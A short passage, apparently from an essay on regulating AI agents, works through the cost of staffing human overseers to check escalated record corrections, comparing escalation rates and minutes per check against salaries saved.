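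The other objection is that strict limits cost more than the agents save. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main attraction of agents, their autonomy. Assigning five people to six agents does sound extravagant.

Whether five overseers are worth their cost depends on how much the agents do without escalating. Suppose correcting a record by hand takes ten minutes, so one person can correct 36 in six working hours. If the agents make 2,400 corrections a day and escalate a tenth of them, they do the work of about 67 people, and five overseers are cheap by comparison. If the agents make only 240 and escalate all of them, they do the work of fewer than seven people, and the company saves only one or two salaries, before the cost of the agents.

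Cutting each check to one minute would save the company more, but only by giving up most of the checking, because nobody can open two records, enter the figures and compare them in that time. By the same calculation, 240 escalations would then need only two people, saving three salaries. If most corrections need a four-minute check, the company should probably keep making them by hand.
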